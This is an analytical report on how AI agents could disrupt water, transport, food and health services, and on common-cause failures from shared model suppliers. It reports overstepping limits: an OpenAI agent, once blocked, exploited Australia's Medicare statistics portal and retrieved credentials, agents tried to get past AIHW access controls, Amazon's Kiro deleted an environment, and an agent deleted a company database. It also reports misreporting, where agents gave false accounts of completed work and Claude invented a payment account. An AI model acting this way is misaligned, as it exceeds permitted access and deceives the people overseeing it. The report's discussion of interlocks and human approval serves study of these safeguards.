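These messages did very little damage, because a polite email takes only a few seconds to read. But a researcher's inbox has no moderators and no monthly limit, and an email from an agent can closely resemble one from a student or a colleague abroad. If such messages became common, researchers would have to spend longer sorting them or start ignoring strangers, including those with real questions about their work.

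## Water and transport

Papers and emails from AI agents have mostly taken up researchers' time. In water and transport, an agent's error could also interrupt a physical service in two ways.

An agent that can command equipment can disrupt service directly, for example by wrongly starting a pump, changing a chemical dose or setting a train's route. An agent that works only in the office can disrupt it indirectly if its error removes something operators need, such as a maintenance record, a staff rota or a message about a fault. Lost billing data usually matters less, because water keeps flowing while the company sorts out its invoices.

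Maintenance records have fewer safeguards than equipment does, although direct control of equipment sounds more dangerous. Engineers have long designed equipment to withstand bad commands, whether from a tired operator or a faulty sensor.

### From a command to the tap

Every day, water operators decide which pumps to run, how high to fill a tank and how much of the treatment chemical alum to add. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* reports that 93% of North American water utilities have a supervisory control system, known as SCADA, which lets staff monitor and control equipment from a screen. An operator enters a target, or "setpoint", such as a chlorine level, and a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC) adjusts the dosing pump to reach it.

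Suppose an agent sets the chlorine target ten times too high. In a well-designed plant, several things could keep the error from reaching the tap:

- The PLC may reject any target outside a fixed range.
- The dosing pump may be too small to deliver that much chlorine.
- An interlock, a rule that stops equipment under certain conditions, may shut the pump down.
- A sensor further along may set off an alarm, so that an operator takes over by hand.
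- Treated water often sits in a storage tank first, which dilutes the error and gives staff time to find it.

Not every plant has all of these safeguards, but they work the same way whoever or whatever sent the command, so they don't depend on the agent behaving well.

### AI in water today

Language-model agents seem to have little direct control over water supplies so far. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found no explicit examples of generative AI in operational technology in any sector it examined. Some of its sources on water were already out of date, and utilities have since begun to experiment. Hampton Roads Sanitation District in Virginia, which runs 14 wastewater plants, has piloted generative AI to optimise power use and chemical dosing, according to Xylem, a water technology company. Xylem does not specify whether the AI could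 change a dose without a person's approval.

Other projects do not give agents control of water networks. The Dutch water research institute KWR has connected agents to EPANET, a program that simulates water networks. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026) describes a prototype for Jordan that detects anomalies and writes reports. The prototype's developers say it would need safety validation and regulatory approval before it could control a live network.

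A guest column in Water Online (2026) goes further and describes an agent that sends setpoint changes straight to a PLC and explains them to a manager afterwards. The column's real example is a treatment plant in Cuxhaven, Germany, that used an earlier kind of software to cut its aeration energy use by 30%. Asset management, the work of tracking and maintaining pipes and pumps, also makes almost no use of AI, according to WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), which surveyed 100 water professionals in August 2026.

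### Testing direct control

Researchers have started to test direct control by AI agents, mostly in simulations. In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two language-model agents control of seven simulated sewer pumps, based on a real system in eastern China. The real pumps start when the water in a storage tank reaches a fixed level. The agents also read official storm warnings, so they could start pumping before the rain arrived. Across ten past storms, the agents cut flooding and sewage overflow by 69% to 91% compared with the fixed rule.

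This is a large improvement. As a sensible precaution, the system falls back on an established control strategy if a proposed action breaks the operating rules. But the researchers found that rewording the agents' instructions with synonyms changed the results. Even for the steadiest of the four models they tried, performance varied by about 5% of its average. All ten events were real storms with official warnings, so the comparison doesn't show how the agents would respond to a false alarm.

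The review *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* explains that such variation is a problem because industrial control depends on equipment responding the same way every time, while a language model's output can change with its prompt or version. It recommends that a model's proposals be checked against engineering rules and approved by a human before they affect equipment. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) likewise have separate software check every proposal.

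It matters where those rules are. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a framework for a water treatment setting, puts alarm thresholds and prohibited actions in the model's prompt. It also limits the model to proposing how much water to drain from a tank and for how long, and it evaluates each proposal. These extra restrictions matter because an agent can act against a written order, as Helix did at the University of Cincinnati.

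*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for a real air-drying plant. Every command goes through the same code outside the model, which checks whether the agent may change that setting, whether the value is within range, and whether a person has recently adjusted the plant. The code also limits how far and how often the agent can change a setpoint. It then reads the new value back from the equipment, so staff don't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

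### A missing repair request

The indirect route can get around these protections without any bad commands. Suppose a water company asks an agent to close duplicate requests in its maintenance system. Two requests concern the same chlorine sensor. One is for routine cleaning, and the other is for a replacement because the sensor has started to read too high.

| Step | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
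| 1. The company lets the agent close maintenance requests | Plausible | Agents edit records in other businesses, but AI is rare in this part of the water industry |
| 2. The agent closes the replacement request as a duplicate | Documented in other industries | Agents have deleted records and files that their owners needed |
| 3. The agent reports that it closed only duplicates | Documented in other settings | Agents have given false reports of completed work |
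| 4. The sensor reads too high, so the PLC adds too little chlorine | Plausible | The PLC has no other measure of the chlorine level |
| 5. No alarm sounds | Plausible | The alarm may use the same faulty sensor |
| 6. Staff's own water tests miss the problem, and poorly disinfected water reaches homes | Speculative | Several routine checks would have to fail |
| 7. People become ill | Speculative | The water would also have to contain enough harmful germs |

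If an AI agent closes a repair request for a faulty chlorine sensor at a water treatment plant, the most likely outcome is that someone tests a water sample, notices that the chlorine is low and replaces the sensor. The limits and interlocks in the plant's programmable logic controller would not have helped, because the controller was responding correctly to a wrong reading. Safeguards depend on working sensors, which in turn depend on people knowing when to repair them. A second sensor would protect the plant much better, unless the agent had also closed a request to repair that one.

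### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

An office computer failure has already stopped a major physical service, although no AI agent was involved. In May 2021, criminals encrypted office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive recounts that an employee found a ransom note just before 5 a.m. on 7 May and a supervisor ordered the pipeline to stop. By 6:10 a.m., staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of it.

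The staff stopped the pipeline themselves because they did not know how far the malicious software had spread and wanted to keep it out of the computers that control the pipeline. They moved some fuel manually but did not begin restarting the whole system until the evening of 12 May. The pipeline can carry more than 100 million gallons a day, so the shutdown delayed roughly 500 million gallons, minus whatever staff moved under manual control. Drivers panic-bought fuel, and many petrol stations ran out.

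The company's finance systems took much longer to recover. Blount told senators on 8 June that seven of them were only then coming back (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Fuel had been flowing for almost four weeks by then, so the pipeline could evidently run without them. The company had shut the pipeline down because it was uncertain about the control system.

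An agent's mistake would usually create less uncertainty than ransomware, because a deleted folder doesn't spread from one computer to another. But an agent that had used unfamiliar credentials, or given a false report of its work, could leave staff unsure what else it had changed. If the agent might have reached the control system, staff could reasonably decide to shut down, as Colonial's did.

### Trains, planes and ambulances

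Transport also has physical safeguards, but they protect some operations much better than others. On a railway, a dispatcher decides where each train goes, and the signalling system sets the routes. Its interlocking blocks any route that could bring a train into conflict with another. It would block such a request from an AI agent just as it would from a person, so the likely result is a delay rather than a collision.

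If an AI agent sends an ambulance to the wrong address, no automatic safeguard stops the dispatch, and the crew may not discover the mistake until they arrive.

Airlines are especially exposed to indirect disruption. A flight needs a rested crew, a flight plan and current maintenance records, and airlines manage all three with office software. If an agent scrambled the crew rosters, airworthy planes would stay on the ground, much as a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights in 2024. These railway, ambulance and airline examples are projections, not recorded agent failures.

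### Driverless cars in a power cut

Road vehicles provide better evidence of how automation behaves in unusual conditions. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

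Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. This precaution had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind.

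A queue like this can grow quickly. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers here are illustrative. If cars send 100 requests a minute and staff can answer 50, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After 20 minutes it holds 1,000 requests, and the next car to ask must wait 20 minutes, probably in the middle of a junction. Some of the stalled cars also blocked each other, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so staff may have needed to move one before they could free another.

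Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's account largely supports this view. The company has since started giving its cars information about power cuts so they can proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. The change may matter even more in an earthquake or flood, when cars could lose all contact with remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could then block roads.

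A driverless car like Waymo's has one job, turning sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. A language-model agent may be given almost any office task, so its designers can't easily list every situation in which it should stop. The two have also tended to fail in opposite ways. Waymo's cars stopped and asked for help too often, while the agents at PocketOS and Cincinnati carried on when they should have asked.

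The San Francisco power cut is therefore useful evidence about relying on human approval, though poor evidence of how a language-model agent would behave in a power cut. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that AI systems wait for a person's approval before high-consequence actions, such as restoring a failed service, but warn that too many alerts can overwhelm operators. If a water company's agents all asked for approval during the same storm, their requests could form a queue like Waymo's.

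A train that stops at a red signal is usually safe, but stopping can itself be hazardous for a car on an expressway. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and Reuters (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". Caixin Global (2026) reports that the failure appears to have triggered the cars' safety stops, and mentions minor collisions but no injuries. Gioino (2026) writes in Fortune that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

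### No confirmed agent failure

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a language-model agent disrupting a water or transport service without an attacker involved. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) describes the nearest case in water, a January 2026 attack on a Mexican utility by an intruder using AI tools, mainly Anthropic's Claude. The AI identified a link to the control system as a valuable target, although the intruder had not explicitly asked it to look for one. It then tried and failed to guess passwords.

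The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring, because few agents control water equipment and so few have had the opportunity to fail. Crichton and colleagues also found in 2024 that critical sectors had no established channel for sharing information about AI incidents, or even a clear idea of what counted as one. A utility that lost a few maintenance requests would have little reason to announce it. It is even less clear whether agents have caused incidents in railways, aviation and dispatch, since the public might hear of an agent's mistake there only as "an IT problem".

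### How much protection do physical safeguards give?

Those who think disaster unlikely can cite the July 2026 attacks on American water systems. In Braham, Minnesota, attackers disabled controls for the city's well and treatment plant, and residents relied for a time on water stored in a tower. In Plymouth, attackers cut communications with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but operators kept the service running by hand. LevelBlue, a security company, reports no effect on water levels or quality there. If stored water and manual operation can maintain service during a deliberate attack, they should usually be able to do so when an AI agent makes a mistake.

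The engineering consultancy West Yost counters in *AI Guardrails #4* that connections between the office and the plant are weakening this protection. An agent has permission to be in the system, so security software that looks for intruders may not notice when the agent goes wrong. In a position paper, West Yost adds that the main US law on water security dates from a time when people controlled these systems and the chief digital threat was an outsider breaking in. An attack on a water plant tends to be obvious because screens go dark or pumps stop, but an agent that lowers a chemical dose slightly each week to save money might go unnoticed for months.

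West Yost sells advice to utilities and gives no example of this happening, but it identifies a real gap in the evidence from Minnesota. Operators there knew something was wrong and could take over. Manual control is of little use when the screen shows normal readings, because operators then have little reason to take over.

Physical safeguards probably make it very unlikely that an agent's error alone would cause a mass poisoning or a train collision. They offer less protection against an interruption, partly because many of them work by stopping the service. A reserve such as Braham's tower could supply the city only until it was empty. Safeguards also have to remain independent of the agent. An interlock can block a bad command from an agent, but not if the same agent can change the interlock's settings or close the request to repair it.

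## Food supply and health services

Engineers built water plants and railways to withstand bad commands. Food distribution and health care have far less of this protection because people do much of the work by acting on records. A warehouse worker loads whatever is on the picking list, and a nurse gives the dose on the chart. If the list or chart is wrong, a shop can go without milk or a patient can get the wrong drug, even when all the equipment works correctly.

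A missing record mostly causes delay, since nobody prepares for an order or appointment they don't know about. Incorrect information can be worse, because people trust it and act on it. Even accurate records can compromise privacy if the wrong people see them.

### From forecast to shelf

A carton of milk typically reaches a supermarket through a series of records:

1. Software forecasts how many cartons the shop will sell, mainly from past sales.
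2. It subtracts the cartons that the shop already has in stock or on order, according to its records.
3. It sends the distributor an electronic order for the difference.
4. The distributor's warehouse system reserves the milk and produces a picking list.
5. A refrigerated lorry delivers the milk, and the shop adds it to its stock record. Each sale at the till then reduces the recorded stock by one.

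A shop might have 600 cartons of milk, sell 200 a day and reorder when its recorded stock falls to 400. If an agent tidying up the data enters 6,000 instead of 600, the shelf will be empty three days later, but the recorded stock will still be 5,400. With no milk to sell, the shop makes no more sales, so the recorded stock never falls to the level that triggers an order. The forecasting software may also treat the missing sales as a lack of demand and plan smaller orders for the following weeks.

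In a single shop, this is a nuisance. Someone sees the empty shelf, counts the stock and phones in an order. The problem would be harder to fix if the agent had made the same change for 500 shops. The distributor would first receive far too few orders and might buy less from the dairy. It would then receive hundreds of urgent orders at once. Supply chain researchers call this the bullwhip effect, in which a modest change in what shops order becomes larger for each supplier further up the chain.

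Other errors in the chain would come to light at different speeds.

| Agent's error | Likely result | When someone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the forecast too low | The shop orders too little | When the shelf empties, within days for fresh food |
| Cancels a real order as a duplicate | The lorry leaves without the goods | At the next delivery |
| Deletes a cold store's temperature log | The distributor may throw away safe food, because it can't prove that the food stayed cold | At the next check of the log |
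| Fills a gap in the log with normal temperatures | Spoiled food may reach shops | Possibly only when customers complain or fall ill |

The last error, the false log entries, is the most dangerous, even though it doesn't affect the refrigerators themselves. Many cold stores have a separate alarm that sounds when the air gets too warm, usually in time for staff to act. But if the alarm failed, or if staff relied on the log to decide what was safe to sell, the false entries would leave them without the evidence they needed.

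How long a shop can cope without deliveries depends on its stock divided by its daily sales. Tinned food may last for weeks, but fresh milk, bread and salad run out in a few days, partly because a larger stock would spoil. A full warehouse is of limited help if its staff don't know what each shop needs.

These are projections. There appears to be no confirmed public case of an AI agent disrupting a food distributor by accident.

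### Three weeks without ordering systems

A cyberattack on United Natural Foods (UNFI), the biggest supplier to the supermarket chain Whole Foods, shows what can happen when a food distributor loses its ordering systems. The company discovered an intruder's activity on its network on 5 June 2025. According to The Record, it took some systems offline to contain the damage, including those used to fulfil and distribute orders. Local news outlets soon published pictures of empty shelves.

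UNFI supplies about 30,000 shops and deals with 11,000 suppliers, as Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) reports. By 15 June it was again receiving orders and delivering across North America. UNFI (2025) announced on 26 June that electronic ordering and invoicing were working again and that deliveries were at "more normalized levels". In mid-July its chief executive told analysts that operations were back to normal.

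The company expected to lose $350–400 million in sales, out of a total of about $31.7 billion for the year, according to Claims Journal (2025). This gives a rough idea of how much food failed to arrive:

- Normal sales: $31.7 billion ÷ 365 days ≈ $87 million a day
- Lost sales: $350–400 million ÷ $87 million ≈ 4 to 4.6 days' worth

If all of the loss fell in the three weeks before ordering resumed, UNFI lost about a fifth of its usual sales over that period. A distributor can evidently still move a lot of food without its main systems, though some shops received almost nothing for days. Customers could often buy the same goods elsewhere, but that would be harder in a small town with one shop.

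An agent's error would probably affect fewer systems than the UNFI incident did. But UNFI knew on the first day that something was wrong, so its staff could switch to other ways of working. After an error in stock data, the ordering systems would keep running and sending out wrong orders. Recovery could also be slow, though for a different reason. A backup would only restore last week's records, so staff would have to count the stock to establish what is in the warehouse now.

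### Agents in shops and on farms

Researchers have tested, on a very small scale, whether agents can manage stock. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine for months at a time. The agent had to email suppliers, order snacks and drinks, restock the machine and set prices. Some models made a good profit in their best runs, but every model had runs that collapsed, often because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order. In one run, an agent assumed its goods had arrived before they had. When it failed to restock the machine, it decided the business had closed, and it later tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

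That mistake closely resembles the one in the milk example, because the agent relied on an assumption about stock that nobody had checked against the shelf. Newer models have done much better in later versions of the test. In a real case in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office, in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude sold some goods at a loss and, for a time, told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. The harm was trivial, but a wholesaler's customers given the same instruction might send much larger sums.

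Risks in farming develop more slowly. Tzachor, Devare and colleagues (2022) warn in *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities* that a system designed only to maximise crop yields could recommend too much fertiliser or pesticide, which would damage soil and pollute rivers. This would be a form of specification gaming. They also worry about many farms depending on the same systems, and about farm data that is unreliable or doesn't fit local conditions. Among other remedies, they propose testing new systems in controlled settings before farmers adopt them widely.

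The paper is a warning based on how such systems work, and it predates today's agents. Farmers also have some protection because they have weeks during a season to notice bad advice. But farmers who miss the right week to plant can't recover it the way they could restore lost data from a backup.

### What a hospital's records control

Health care depends on at least four kinds of record that an agent might handle. An error in each would do a different kind of damage:

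- **Scheduling.** An agent asked to fill gaps in a clinic's diary might move an urgent scan to a later date because it had no information about the urgency.
- **Patient records.** It might file a test result under another patient with the same name, leaving one patient untreated and the other worried for no reason.
- **Prescriptions.** It might renew a drug that a doctor had stopped, or enter milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousandfold error.
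- **Messages.** It might tell a patient that a result was normal when it wasn't, or send the right message to the wrong person.

Hospitals have checks against the medication errors an AI agent might make, since people make the same mistakes. Prescribing software warns about unusual doses, pharmacists review orders, and nurses confirm a patient's name and date of birth. These checks work best on errors that look odd. A pharmacist would probably question a thousandfold overdose, but has no reason to look for a prescription that nobody entered.

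Delays in health services can contribute to deaths. In June 2024, criminals carried out a cyberattack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for several London hospitals. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. King's College Hospital later confirmed that a patient had died and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. No AI agent was involved, and an agent would have to make a very large error to cause disruption on this scale, but losing even one test result can harm a patient.

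### Testing agents on medical records

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated hospital record system containing 100 patient profiles based on real, anonymised records. Doctors wrote 300 tasks for agents. Half involved finding information, such as a patient's most recent blood sugar level. The other half involved changing the record, for example by entering a blood pressure reading or ordering a referral. In one task, the agent had to check a patient's magnesium level and, if it was low, order the correct dose of replacement magnesium.

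The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of the tasks. It succeeded in 85% of those that only required finding information, but in 54% of those that required an action. Errors in these actions can harm patients. For example, a wrong order for magnesium or potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm.

These failure rates overstate the danger in some ways. Some agents failed because they answered in a full sentence when the task called for a number, which would hardly matter on a ward. The simulation also had no pharmacist to catch a bad order. The models are now old, and better design around a model helps a great deal. *MedAgentBench v2* (2025) reports that an improved agent using GPT-4.1 completed 91% of the original tasks, and 98% once it could store lessons from its earlier failures. Even at 98%, a hospital that gave an agent 1,000 such tasks a day would have to find about 20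 unlabelled failures among them.

The harm each failure could do matters more than the number of failures. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that family doctors had referred to specialists for advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test the patient needed. The study tested advice, so it doesn't show how often an agent would carry out a harmful action. The best models gave safer recommendations than the generalist doctors in the study, which is a fair reason to use AI in medicine.

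Omissions are a particular problem for the usual safeguard, a doctor who approves the agent's work. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested that safeguard in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 family doctors a set of patients' messages with replies that AI had supposedly drafted, and planted errors in four of the drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

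The doctors were taking part in a simulation, and they may take more care with their own patients, whom they know better. On the other hand, they had only a short list of messages and no patients waiting. The result fits Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which most testers clicked "approve". It suggests that a doctor's signature on a message is weaker evidence that the doctor checked it than a patient would assume.

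### The Medicare statistics portal

In the most serious documented case involving a health service, an agent got into a system that its deployer had no permission to enter. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government agency Services Australia runs a website where researchers can look up statistics about it, such as spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of remarks by Anthony Albanese on 24 September, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to this portal on 18 June. (It was already 19 June in Australia.)

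OpenAI had asked an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The portal repeatedly blocked its requests. The agent then found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public search page, without an account or password. Albanese said the agent read public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

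Albanese said that investigators did not believe the agent had accessed any personal information, and that there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had accessed only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

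Marles also said that the system itself had "not been in any way compromised". On the evidence so far, this is true of the Medicare system that holds patients' claims, but it is hard to accept for the portal. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's later account that the model ran commands on the service and retrieved internal files and credentials. An agent that could do that might also have been able to alter the published statistics, although nobody has reported that it did.

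OpenAI told Services Australia in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes this email and uses documents released to parliament to reconstruct how news of the breach spread.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
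| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency alerts Australia's cyber security centre | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
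| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI caused most of the delay. It took almost two months to find the incident in its own records and another four weeks to tell anyone in the government. The company has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). But Services Australia had not noticed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the investigation would also examine why. For almost three months, Services Australia therefore had no reason to change the credentials that the AI agent had retrieved.

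The portal was an old system, and its separation from the rest of Medicare was probably the main reason the incident stayed small. The minister responsible has asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's better-protected open data site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

### The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare

Agents also visited the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), which publishes national health statistics. According to Information Age's timeline, the first attempt came just before the Medicare breach, when the agent failed to get what it was looking for from AIHW and moved on to Services Australia. Cable and colleagues found further attempts on 20 and 21 June by agents looking for data on medicines. Mint reports that anti-bot measures blocked those agents on the main website, so they downloaded a public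 file from a server that AIHW uses for testing before release.

Marles told reporters that the agents' contact with AIHW and two state agencies appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. OpenAI's account of the AIHW contact is consistent with the claim about public information. OpenAI says the agents obtained aggregate statistics that appear to have been public, accessed no medical records and did not compromise AIHW's systems. But it also acknowledges that the agents tried and failed to get past AIHW's access controls, which isn't normal use of a statistics website.

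At the Victorian Department of Health, one of the two state agencies, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and details of how the reporting system was set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. It found no sign that the agents had reached individual medical records or identifiable survey answers.

### Which harms have occurred

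The Australian cases were failures of confidentiality, since an agent read files that their owner had closed to it, but on the evidence so far no patient lost any privacy. By contrast, the 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. The difference is partly explained by the agent's task, which was to find an average for a community, so individual records would have been of little use. An agent asked about a particular person might look for such records.

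There is no confirmed public case of an AI agent accidentally delaying patients' care or food deliveries. Large-scale delays of this kind would probably become public, because cancelled clinics and empty shelves are easy to see.

Agents have produced a lot of wrong information in tests and in Anthropic's shop, but a wrong entry in a patient's chart looks the same whether a doctor or an agent made it. Hospitals could find out how often agents are responsible only if their record systems stored which entries an agent had written and staff checked this when they investigated a mistake.

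## Dependence on a few companies' models

A hospital could log every entry its agent makes and still be unable to examine the model that produced them. That model usually belongs to another company, which may also supply the hospital's software vendors and other hospitals in the same city. Claude Opus 4.6 appears repeatedly even among the few incidents on public record. It powered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the agent that reviewed the others' work at the University of Cincinnati, and two of the six agents in *Agents of Chaos*.

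Private ownership adds to the risk because customers have little control over the models they use. A business can't inspect a commercial model for weaknesses before relying on it, and the owner decides when to change, restrict or withdraw it. A water company that tests its agent thoroughly in March may find it running on a different model by June. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version, but generally only until the developer retires that version. Cloud services and automatic software updates create the same kind of dependence.

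### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure happens when several systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. Such failures can make a disaster far more likely even if each system fails only as often as before.

Suppose that 100 water companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month, and that their failures are independent. On average, one company fails each month. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to pick ten companies out of 100, so the chance that exactly ten fail is:

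17.3 trillion × 0.01^10 × 0.99^90 ≈ 1 in 14 million

Adding the chances of 11, 12 and so on brings the odds of ten or more failing together to about 1 in 13 million.

Now suppose that half of each company's risk comes from a supplier they all share. Each month, each company has a 0.5% chance of failing on its own, and there is a 0.5% chance that the supplier fails and causes all 100 to fail. The average is still very close to one failure a month, but the chance of ten or more companies failing together is now about 0.5% a month, or roughly one in four over five years.

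A water company could not distinguish these two situations using only its own record, because its risk is about 1% in both. That would require knowing which suppliers all 100 companies use.

The example assumes that a supplier's failure stops every customer, which is rarely true. But stopping a tenth of them would be enough to cause a failure of the size in the example.

### The CrowdStrike update

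The best-known recent common-cause failure, which did not involve AI agents, was the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software, and they crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number at 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

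The error was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update told Falcon to check a 21st piece of data when the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they allowed any value in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The company also released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers. It has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates.

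CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to the times in Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Recovery took much longer, because staff had to repair each crashed computer by hand. CrowdStrike reported on 29 July, ten days after the update, that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals by checking which of their internet services stopped responding. They detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The affected services included:

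- 239 that bore directly on patient care, such as systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies
- 169 that supported hospital operations, such as staff rotas
- 58 used in research, such as databases for clinical trials

The team timed recoveries by scanning hospitals' internet addresses. Where it could do this, service returned within six hours in 58% of cases and took more than two days in 8%. Because the measurements came from outside the hospitals, they don't show how well staff coped or whether any patient was harmed. The study covered only hospitals that use record software from one company, Epic.

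A bad update to an AI model would probably be easier to reverse. Most commercial models run on a supplier's computers, so the supplier could restore the old version without anyone visiting a hospital. But the fault might be less obvious than a crashed computer. An agent running on a slightly worse model might keep working and file some test results under the wrong patients, and restoring the old model would not correct those records.

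Other suppliers have caused widespread outages since. Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* mentions a 15-hour failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. A month later, a small change at Cloudflare, which manages web traffic, made a configuration file larger than expected and caused crashes across its network.

### Amazon's disputed outage

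An AI agent working inside a large supplier could start such a failure, and the Financial Times reported that this had happened on a small scale at AWS. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. They said Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that outages involving AI tools had been "small but entirely foreseeable".

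Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on AWS, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. The company has since required a second person's review for access to live systems.

Amazon did not say whether Kiro had deleted anything. Its explanation and the anonymous sources' account could both be true, because an agent can do this kind of damage only if someone has given it too much access. PocketOS lost its database through a similar combination of an agent's action and excessive access. Amazon argues that the same fault could have occurred with any developer tool, or with a person working by hand. Either could have been given too much access, but an engineer with that access might not have chosen to delete the whole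 environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that blames the user.

The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In March 2026, after reports of outages on its shopping site, Amazon acknowledged that one of them had involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. The tool had drawn the advice from an out-of-date internal wiki.

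The documented harm in December was therefore slight. The case matters mainly because AWS hosts many other organisations' systems, and the same mistake in its storage or database services could have affected many of them at once.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

An organisation might try to protect itself by using a second company's model as a backup or to check the first. This works only if the two models tend to fail on different tasks.

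*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More worryingly, so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

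Two models in the study, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection and no easy way to discover this.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar result for forecasting. It compares the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. However, GPT-4o is now old, and newer models may behave differently.

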